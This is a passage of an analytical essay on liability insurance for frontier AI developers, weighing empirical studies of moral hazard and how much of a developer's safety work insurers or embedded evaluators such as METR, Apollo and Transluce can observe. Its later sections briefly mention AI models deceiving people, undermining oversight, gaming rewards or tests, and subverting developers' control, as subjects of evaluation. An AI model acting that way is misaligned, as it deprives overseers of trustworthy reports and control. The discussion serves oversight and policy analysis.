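The table probably understates what some owners could lose. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy also costs a company's owners its future profits. If the developer's owners would lose $60 billion in total from bankruptcy, preventing the $50 billion accident would be worth $60 million a year to them, and they would pay for the precaution. But insurance could also weaken their incentive more. A $22 billion claim would bankrupt the uninsured developer, whereas the insured one would pay $17 billion and survive. Insurance would therefore reduce the value of preventing that accident from $60 million to $17 million a year.

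Evans and Gilpatric also find that care can fall very low if a company is more afraid of failing commercially than of being sued. Trout thinks this describes many AI start-ups, which spend heavily and depend on investors who expect fast growth. Future profits give such a company a reason to avoid accidents, but also a reason to release its models before its rivals do.

### How much cover could developers buy?

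A developer probably could not buy $10 billion of cover. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could provide one company with at most about $20 billion, but that is for risks they have studied for decades. He notes that the largest property and liability policies, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions, and that some companies hold several. For catastrophic AI risks, his conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, and that few insurers would sell much more than $500 million.

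Investors might provide more cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The article assumes five developers would each pay about $10 million a year and investors would want an annual return of 10 to 14 percent. This would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million for the whole industry, perhaps growing to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

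The bond's high price could strengthen the developer's incentive to take precautions. Under the proposal, investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and charge five to seven times that because the risk is so uncertain. If this markup stayed proportional, lowering the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the developer's yearly payment on a $5 billion bond by $25 million to $35 million, instead of the $5 million it would save without the markup. Together with the $20 million the developer gains by protecting its own assets, that would cover the $30 million precaution.

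But someone would have to detect the improvement. AI Frontiers suggests an independent index of each developer's safety practices, which would set part of the developer's payment. The index would need to detect a change of 1 in 1,000 in the yearly chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it couldn't, the markup would only make the bond more expensive.

### Trout's case for insurance

So far the comparison has been with a developer whose only problem is a lack of assets. Trout argues this is too narrow, because many other things make companies careless before they buy insurance. His employer sells AI cover, though he says it did not fund this research.

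Trout starts from an ideal world in which liability works as intended, then allows for the distortions that reduce care in practice. Buying insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, while insurers' efforts to prevent losses increase it. If these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance has what he calls a net regulatory effect, meaning that companies cause less harm than they would without it. If moral hazard is stronger, insurance has a net hazard effect. A net regulatory effect is possible only if companies were already taking the wrong amount of care, so Trout looks for industries with large distortions.

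Judgment-proofness is the standard example. Competition is another, because a company may neglect safety research if its rivals can copy the results or if other spending does more for its market share. Customers may not be able to tell which products are safe. Companies in one industry share a reputation, so each can benefit from the others' care while spending less on its own. A company short of money may cut safety spending to survive, and one that expects a government rescue may take more risks (Trout calls this charity hazard). Managers may also be overconfident or pay too little attention to very rare disasters.

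For frontier AI, Trout mainly emphasizes the race for market share, the ease of copying safety research, the industry's shared reputation and founders' optimism. He cites reports of rushed safety evaluations and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be a higher priority. This is reasonable evidence that developers take too little care, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is or whether insurance would reduce it.

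Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the main problem, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier papers. He asked whether each company could survive a $20 billion liability, a figure he chose because it was the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money. These judgments rest on finances from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since. For a $50 billion or $500 billion accident, though, many more developers would be judgment-proof, and insurance could do little about it.

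### Whether his case survives when care is unseen

Trout writes that insurance corrects judgment-proofness to the extent that the insurer can observe how much care a developer takes and adjust the premium to match. The race for market share is harder to correct. He accepts that fair premiums alone would not change it, because a developer would face the same costs and benefits as before. Insurers would have to intervene in other ways, such as enforcing safety codes, funding research or lobbying for stricter regulation.

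Funding research is the most promising of these when the insurer can't observe care. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would gain no matter which of them used the results, and it could fund the work without inspecting anyone. But the developers would still have to apply the results. They would probably adopt a free method that also improved their products. If a method delayed releases, a developer with full cover at a fixed premium would have no financial reason to use it, and the insurer couldn't tell whether it had.

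Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, based on the record of cyber insurance. Trout concedes to them that insurers will struggle to price the technological risk of a particular developer, and that this takes away an important tool. He replies that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack specific protections, as cyber insurers do with customers who don't use multi-factor authentication. They can also base premiums on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the sectors it serves. Such a premium might discourage a developer from deploying a model too widely, but it wouldn't reward more thorough testing.

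When insurers cannot observe care, Trout's argument supports insurance as a way to fund research and restrain activity, but not as a way to make each developer more careful. Whether the overall effect is good depends on the size of the accident. Trout favours requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of catastrophe cover. For the developer in the worked case, an unpriced $2 billion policy would barely affect its reasons to prevent a $50 billion accident, so even modestly useful research by the insurer could produce a net regulatory effect. The same policy would remove the developer's whole financial incentive to prevent a $1 billion accident, and the insurer's research would have to make up for that.

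The effect of the requirement also depends on what counts towards it. Most of the laws Shavell examined let a company count its own assets towards the required sum. Under such a law, a developer with $20 billion would not have to buy any insurance. Trout would not allow this for AI, nor would he let a developer use a captive insurer, which it owns itself, because neither brings in an outside insurer.

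A different kind of partial cover would avoid most of the moral hazard. According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil prefers insurance that pays only after a company has exhausted its own assets. In the worked case, the developer would pay the first $20 billion of any claim and the insurer the next $5 billion. The developer would have as much to lose from a $3 billion or $10 billion accident as if it had no insurance, even if the insurer knew nothing about its safety work. After a $50 billion accident, victims would receive $25 billion instead of $20 billion. But the developer's premiums would fund compensation that it could not have paid anyway, so it would be unlikely to buy this cover unless the law required it.

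## Does liability insurance make people less careful in practice?

People who expect to have accidents have more reason to buy insurance, a tendency economists call adverse selection. The insured may therefore have more accidents than the uninsured even if their policies don't change how they behave, so comparing the two groups does not settle the question. The better studies use changes in cover that the insured did not choose, such as a new law or an employer's benefit. Most of these studies are about driving, because crashes are common and well recorded.

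### Drivers

Most American states made car insurance compulsory after 1970. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) used these laws and data up to 1998 to estimate how insurance affects road deaths. Using a method called instrumental variables, they first measured how much the laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers. They then related deaths to that reduction alone, leaving out insurance that drivers bought or dropped for their own reasons. The method works if the laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured.

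According to the 2003 working-paper version, the laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9 percent, and each one-point fall in that share raised road deaths by about 2 percent. This is a large effect given that careless drivers risk their own lives as well as their money.

The 2 percent figure is open to doubt. Together, the two results imply that a compulsory insurance law should raise deaths by about 5 percent. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found a decrease small enough to be due to chance. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. That would offset some of the deaths caused by insurance, but it would also lower the 2 percent estimate, so it doesn't explain why the direct estimate differs from the implied 5 percent increase. Part of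 the reason may be that data on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, which 16 states had adopted by 1975. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries, and injured people can sue only in more serious cases. The laws raised road deaths by about 6 percent, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the United States. States generally introduced no-fault and compulsory insurance together, so Cohen and Dehejia separated their effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance.

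Earlier research on no-fault laws was inconsistent. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that they increased deaths. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two other studies found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate was no longer significant when they used only the years close to each law's adoption, which left them with much less data. If the 6 percent figure is right, it mostly shows that liability deters, because no-fault laws reduce what a careless driver owes, and that would not increase deaths if drivers ignored liability.

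The amount of cover may matter too. Yakovlev and Orr-Magulick (2018), in *On the road again*, found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum cover drivers must buy by law was associated with about 1 percent more road deaths, using data from 48 states between 1982 and 2006. Ten states raised their minimums during that period, and none had a clear rise in deaths beforehand, so legislators were probably not reacting to more dangerous roads.

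But only about 20 percent of drivers buy just the minimum, and a higher minimum should have little effect on the rest. If the drivers who buy the minimum cause a fifth of road deaths, the deaths they cause would have to rise by 5 percent to raise the total by 1 percent. That is a lot for a 10 percent change in a policy limit that many drivers probably don't know. Another reason to be cautious about the 2 percent figure is that compulsory insurance, which Yakovlev and Orr-Magulick also included in their analysis, had a significant link with deaths in only one of their four versions.

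Data on individual drivers give a more direct test. In *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts*, Weisburd (2015) studied people who worked for a large Israeli company between 2001 and 2008 and drove their own cars. Employees under a collective agreement received free car insurance, while those on individual contracts bought their own from the same insurer. According to Weisburd's 2012 draft, employees with company cover paid only a deductible of about $120 after an accident, while those with private cover paid about $160, plus a penalty of $80 to $400 when they renewed the policy.

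Each $100 reduction in what an accident cost the driver raised the yearly chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the 16.3 percent average. Company cover reduced that cost by $235 on average, which implies about 4 extra accidents a year for every 100 drivers.

Employees could not choose their group, but the groups did different jobs and may have driven differently. To check this, in a draft of the study, Weisburd also followed new employees over time and found that accidents rose after their first period of company cover. But the estimates depend on the method, since the effect of a $100 reduction was about twice as large in the draft as in the published version.

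### Studies that found no effect

Weisburd counted accidents that drivers reported to the insurer. A driver who faces a $400 penalty may pay for a small dent privately, while a driver with company cover has less reason to avoid reporting it. Some of the measured difference could therefore come from differences in reporting.

Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, avoided this problem by measuring behaviour directly. He used phone sensors to detect when drivers for a ride company held their phones while driving, which made accidents more likely. Changes in state rules then reduced some drivers' insurance cover. Moral hazard would have led those drivers to put their phones down more often, but Jin found no detectable change. A single text-message warning, by contrast, reduced phone use by 15 percent. He concludes that drivers often don't think about the risk, so changing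 its financial consequences has little effect.

This is good evidence about one dangerous habit, but it doesn't test liability insurance. The cover that shrank paid for drivers' own medical costs and for injuries caused by people who couldn't pay. Drivers had almost unlimited cover for harm to others throughout, so their liability never changed.

Results from other countries are also mixed, though later studies mostly find an effect. According to Yakovlev and Orr-Magulick's review, an early French study found no significant moral hazard, while a later one found it among drivers with less than 15 years' experience. Researchers also found it in the Netherlands. In Quebec, collisions and traffic violations fell after insurers began to base premiums on drivers' records. A Portuguese study estimated that making drivers pay 20 percent of each loss would prevent 1,518 accidents a year. This supports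 partial cover where losses are frequent and small enough for the driver to pay a share.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

Insurers of underground fuel tanks can see much more of their customers' safety effort than car insurers, who see few of the choices that make a driver careful. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines what happened when one state began to use that information.

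In 1988, federal rules required petrol stations and other tank owners to show they could pay for leaks. They could buy private insurance with at least $1 million of cover or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged a flat fee, typically about $100 a tank, and covered most of the cost through petrol taxes. An owner paid the same fee for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to save its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

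Nearly every owner used the subsidised state fund where one existed, and Michigan's owners all had to leave theirs at the same time. This largely removes the problem of adverse selection.

Most leaks come from corrosion, so private insurers could predict much of the risk from facts about the tank:

- its age, size and contents
- what the tank and pipes were made of, and how they were coated
- whether it had one wall or two
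- whether the site had leaked before.

In 2004, Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent. According to the 2009 working-paper version, Zurich also gave discounts of 10 percent each for advanced leak detection and extra protection against corrosion. Another insurer refused to cover unprotected steel tanks from 1975.

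These differences were large enough to change what an owner should buy. A double-walled tank cost at most $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one, but the premiums it saved over 30 years had a present value of more than $5,300 at purchase. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums, while bringing the expense forward cost roughly $2,700. Under a flat fee, the owner would have saved nothing by replacing the tanks early.

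Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change:

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

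Their estimate assumes that, without the change, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as the rates in neighbouring states. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. If its rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the change prevented about 2,000 leaks. That is still a big effect, with Michigan's later leak rate about 27 percent lower than it would have been.

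About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the other half from sites that eventually closed. Sites did not close at a higher rate in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak. So the premiums changed which sites stayed open as well as how owners looked after them.

Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, inspectors tested the ground when a tank closed, and buyers usually tested a site before purchase.

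Michigan's owners moved from insurance at a flat price to insurance priced by risk, and the results support Shavell's prediction about that change. Because the comparison is between two kinds of insurance, it doesn't show whether either kind led to fewer leaks than no insurance would have. An uninsured owner would have had to pay for the whole leak or go bankrupt.

The study also provides little evidence about care that insurers could not see. Preventing leaks takes good equipment and regular work, such as pressure-testing the tanks and recalibrating the monitoring system after each delivery. Insurers encouraged some of this work by giving discounts to owners who hired approved maintenance firms. But Yin and colleagues had no maintenance records, so they couldn't tell whether owners who bought better tanks also became more diligent or relied on the new tanks and did less.

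### Texas drillers and bankruptcy

Many oil and gas wells belong to small firms that own only one or a few and may be judgment-proof. In 2001, Texas required drillers to buy private insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially afterward and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

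The requirement could have improved care in two ways. It made firms pay, through premiums, for damage that they could previously leave to others. It also brought in insurers, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that they based premiums on each driller's safety record and ability to pay. Boomhower attributes the improvement mainly to the fact that firms could no longer use bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage. But a flat premium would have made drillers pay without rewarding them for being careful, so premiums probably had to vary with safety to improve care at the firms that stayed in business.

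According to the American Economic Association's summary, violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers after the law took effect but did not change among large ones. Large drillers could already pay for most of the damage they might cause, so they could escape little of their liability. If insurers' scrutiny were enough to make any firm more careful, large drillers might have improved too, although they may have had fewer violations left to prevent.

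Some of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving the industry. Their exit is good for the environment, but it's different from making a given firm more careful.

Firms can still avoid liability in other ways. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas firms often transfer wells, particularly low-earning ones, and that these are especially likely to go to lower-revenue firms. The new owners are less likely to plug the wells, which leaves an environmental risk. An insurance requirement based on a company's assets therefore has to keep covering the hazard after the company sells it.

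### Police departments

Police liability insurance is closer to an AI developer's in that the insured is an organisation whose employees cause the harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) summarises research by John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago. American towns buy policies that cover their officers' misconduct, often including assault and discrimination. Rappaport thinks such broad cover creates a serious risk of moral hazard but also gives insurers a reason to regulate the police.

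Insurers try to make police departments more careful. They influence rules on car chases and the use of force, audit departments and help train officers, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *John Rappaport on “How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police”*. They also raise prices after claims. Madison, Wisconsin, paid $13 million in lawsuits over three police shootings between 2015 and 2018, and its insurance rates rose by 42 percent over the same period, according to Law360's *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?*.

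It is much less clear whether any of this reduces misconduct. Rappaport says there isn't enough data to prove that insurance has reduced the number of claims. According to the LPE Project, Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

*Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark 2026), a study of Vallejo, California, provides the most recent evidence. For decades, the city shared its liability with other local governments through a pool that set contributions largely by payroll. A city with many police lawsuits therefore paid about the same as a city of similar size with few. By 2017, Vallejo's liabilities were 266 percent of the expected level, and claims against its police made up more than 28 percent of the pool's payouts. The pool responded by requiring Vallejo to bear much more of each loss itself. In July 2018, the city left the pool for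 coverage with a much larger deductible and rapidly rising premiums.

Clark used the records of other California police agencies to estimate how Vallejo would have done without the change. After several months, Vallejo's police were solving about 30 more violent crimes a month than estimated, nearly double their earlier rate. Complaints from the public fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while internal investigations rose from 6 to 12.

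This suggests that liability costs can change how an organisation works, but it is weak evidence about care. Solving crimes is different from avoiding misconduct, for which Clark had no comparable monthly figures. The complaint figures cover two years in one city, with no comparison group. Vallejo also began to pay more of each loss itself, faced premiums that more closely reflected its own record and appointed a risk manager at about the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of these changes.

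Wrongful convictions are a harder case for police insurers. The claims are rare and may arrive decades after the investigation, so an insurer can't learn much from last year's losses or easily tie premiums to current police work. The insurance may therefore create moral hazard that the insurer can't control.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier developers

| Study | Could insurers see care? | Did premiums follow it? | Effect |
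|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Dehejia: wider car insurance, US | Very little | Mainly after accidents | About 2% more deaths per one-point fall in uninsured drivers; not confirmed by the direct estimate |
| Cohen and Dehejia: no-fault laws, US | Very little | Mainly after accidents | About 6% more deaths, from lower liability |
| Yakovlev and Orr-Magulick: higher minimum cover, US | Very little | Mainly after accidents | About 1% more deaths for a 10% higher minimum |
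| Weisburd: employer's car insurance, Israel | Very little | Not for drivers with company cover | 10% more accidents per $100 off their cost |
| Jin: ride-company drivers, US | Phone use, through sensors | No | No detectable change when cover shrank |
| Yin and colleagues: fuel tanks, Michigan | Equipment and leaks, but little daily maintenance | Yes | Leaks fell over 20% more than under flat-priced cover |
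| Boomhower: oil and gas drillers, Texas | Safety record | Yes | Fewer violations by small firms; no clear change among large ones |
| Clark: police, Vallejo | Claims record | More than in the old pool | More crimes solved; no direct measure of misconduct |

The driving studies make it likely that insurance weakens care when premiums don't depend on how careful the insured is, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect for a frontier developer. A driver's policy may cover nearly all the liability from an ordinary crash, whereas OpenAI's reported cover would pay only a small part of a very large claim. Weisburd's drivers also had a strong reason to be careful because they could be hurt in a crash, but an executive who approves an unsafe release usually faces no physical danger from it.

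Jin's explanation for his null result may not apply to companies either. A driver reaches for a phone without thinking about insurance, whereas a developer takes weeks or months to decide how many people to assign to testing, with budgets and legal advice, so it has more opportunity to consider liability. If managers weigh expected losses when they decide, insurance could affect a company more than it affects a distracted driver, although those managers may not bear the losses themselves.

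Michigan's insurers had far more accidents to learn from than insurers of frontier AI would have. Before the change, the state had more than 1,500 leaks a year, enough to show how a tank's age and walls affected its risk of leaking. If five frontier developers each had a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, insurers would see one such accident every 20 years on average. By then the developers would be using very different models and safeguards. Insurers could learn from smaller, more frequent incidents, but only if the precautions that prevent those incidents also prevent serious accidents.

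A leading developer resembles a large Texas driller when the claim is a few hundred million dollars, and a small one when it is $50 billion. The Texas results therefore suggest that requiring insurance would help most with the largest accidents. Insurers are least willing to cover those accidents, though, whereas in Texas they could cover the damage that small drillers could not pay for.

The Michigan result is the most encouraging, but it depended on a precaution that insurers could easily verify. Once an owner had installed a double-walled tank, it stayed in the ground for decades, and an insurer could confirm its age and construction from a few records. An AI developer changes its models every few months, and a test that worked on the last model may miss a new danger in the next one. The Michigan result is therefore a good guide only for precautions that are as easy to verify as a tank's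 second wall. The study did not measure the effect of insurance on a station's daily maintenance, so it provides no basis for estimating the effect on similar work by AI developers.

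## How much of a frontier developer's safety work can an insurer see?

A frontier developer's safety work leaves records that an insurer could check, and the developer publishes some of them. With a major model, it usually releases a system card, which describes the tests it ran and their results. It may also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. An insurer can read all of these for free, but the developer writes them and decides what to leave out.

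An insurer could learn more by making access to private records a condition of cover, though how much more depends on the kind of safety work.

| Kind of effort | What developers publish | What a contract could require | What an insurer could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | A few totals and promises | An audited count of safety staff, their pay and the computing time they use | Payroll, invoices and computer logs | How good the work was, and how much of it the company would have done anyway to improve its product |
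| Evaluation | System cards, risk reports and some outside reviews | Named tests before each release, with dated results and a list of known gaps | Whether the tests ran, for how long and on which version of the model | How hard the testers tried, and which dangers nobody thought to test |
| Deployment restraint | Release dates and some delays | A release plan, and a signed record of every change to it | Dates, approvals and who could use the model inside the company | The real reason for waiting, and what the company would have done without a safety concern |

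### Safety spending

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation of AI models. By comparison, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. An insurer couldn't tell from the $1 billion figure how much Anthropic spends on its own safety researchers or on testing a particular model, because the figure is an expectation about one kind of work.

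Company accounts are unlikely to show an insurer how much a developer spends on safety. They usually report research and development as a single sum, and accounting rules don't define safety research. A company may also describe its spending differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. Anthropic would have reason to stress its safety spending to an insurer that gave a discount for it.

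Safety research also uses computing power, which developers are reluctant to discuss. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says some information, such as information about computing and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish.

OpenAI's record shows the danger of relying on a promise. In July 2023, it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, over the next four years. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team responsible, OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised amount. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then. If this account is right, an insurer that lowered OpenAI's premium because of the 2023 announcement would have rewarded it for work it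 mostly didn't do.

The promise also did not specify how much computing power OpenAI had secured, how much the team would get each year, or which projects counted. An insurance contract could specify a number of computing hours, a deadline and a list of projects, and an auditor could check the computer logs against those terms. Of the three kinds of effort in the table, spending is probably the easiest to write into a contract.

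### Why spending is a poor measure of care

Shavell's model uses a single quantity, *x*, for both care and spending on care. An AI developer's safety spending can be a poor measure of the care it takes, even if an auditor confirms every dollar.

An insurer can't easily tell how much a developer spends on safety, partly because safety work overlaps with product work. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make it both refuse more dangerous requests and be more pleasant to use. For example, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will work inside OpenAI on monitoring and debugging training runs, and on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Fixing a faulty training run saves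 OpenAI money whether or not it prevents an accident, so an accountant could defend counting all of Goodfire's work as safety spending, or only a small part.

The same safety budget can buy very different work. Five skilled researchers looking for new ways to make a model misbehave may find more problems than fifty researchers rerunning standard tests. An insurer would need its own experts to tell the difference, and they might disagree.

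The cost of research is changing as well. In Seikouri's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an Anthropic researcher says that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with help from AI they now try far more. If this is also true of safety experiments, a developer could do more testing this year on a smaller budget than last year's, and an insurer comparing the two budgets would wrongly conclude that the developer had become less careful.

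Safety spending is more useful to an insurer as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank developers. A developer with three safety researchers is unlikely to be testing a frontier model thoroughly, however good they are. An insurer could reasonably refuse to cover that developer even if it didn't know how to compare one that has 200 safety researchers with one that has 300.

### What published evaluations reveal

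Developers publish a fair amount about their testing. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive people or undermine their oversight, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computer systems.

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the organisations that tested its o3 model included the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and three independent groups. They received early versions as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI wrote that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so an insurer can't assume that testers found no problems just because a system card doesn't mention any.

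Some disclosures contain little information. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its training data. OpenAI had written only that the data were diverse and came from the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers.

Even a detailed set of results is hard to interpret. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. It adds that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. A contract could name a test, and an auditor could confirm the score, but the insurer would still have to judge whether the test measured the right thing.

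A good test can also come too late. Until recently, outside groups often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which was then preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies, also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures. For example, testing the model wouldn't reveal whether the company's monitoring software covers every place where the model runs, or whether its staff would respond well to a warning.

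Reviewers whom a developer invites can see more than the public. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. It found that the published text didn't adequately support the section's conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An insurer working only from the public report would not have had this evidence.

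In August, the public and private versions of another Anthropic report differed more subtly. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Seikouri recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. The public wording wasn't false, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

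### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators, the closest thing frontier AI has to an insurer's factory inspectors, can watch a model develop and question the people building it.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

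A developer that can redact an outside assessment can withhold much of the evidence behind it. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers where the redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

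METR had seen much more. Seikouri reports that between August and October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An insurer that read only the public version would have to rely on METR's judgement in the same way.

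OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and another nonprofit, Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could tell.

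Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can examine a few models and some of OpenAI's internal tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or game their rewards. They can also read the models' written reasoning, many transcripts from past tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get further access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

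Assessors' access to employees is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

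These restrictions matter for insurance because conversations may be the best evidence of how carefully people work. A log can show that a test ran for three days, but the person who ran it may know that it needed three weeks, or that a manager had already decided to launch.

However, an insurer would have trouble using what it learned from private conversations with employees, even a justified worry. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A similar procedure could make some observable care contractible, because an insurer could write a confirmed statement into a policy and refuse to pay a claim if the statement turned out to be false.

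An insurer relying on the public report would also learn nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Transluce can't publish results about those models, although the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Whether an insurer could trust the evaluators

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but neither exists yet. By contrast, METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, although the companies they assess supply access and computing power.

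Evaluators may be too close to a company even when it doesn't pay them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. He also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

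An insurance contract could help with the last of these problems. If cover depended on METR keeping its access, Anthropic would lose its insurance by withdrawing that access. That would be a serious threat to a developer that needed insurance to win customers, but a weak one if the developer could manage without it.

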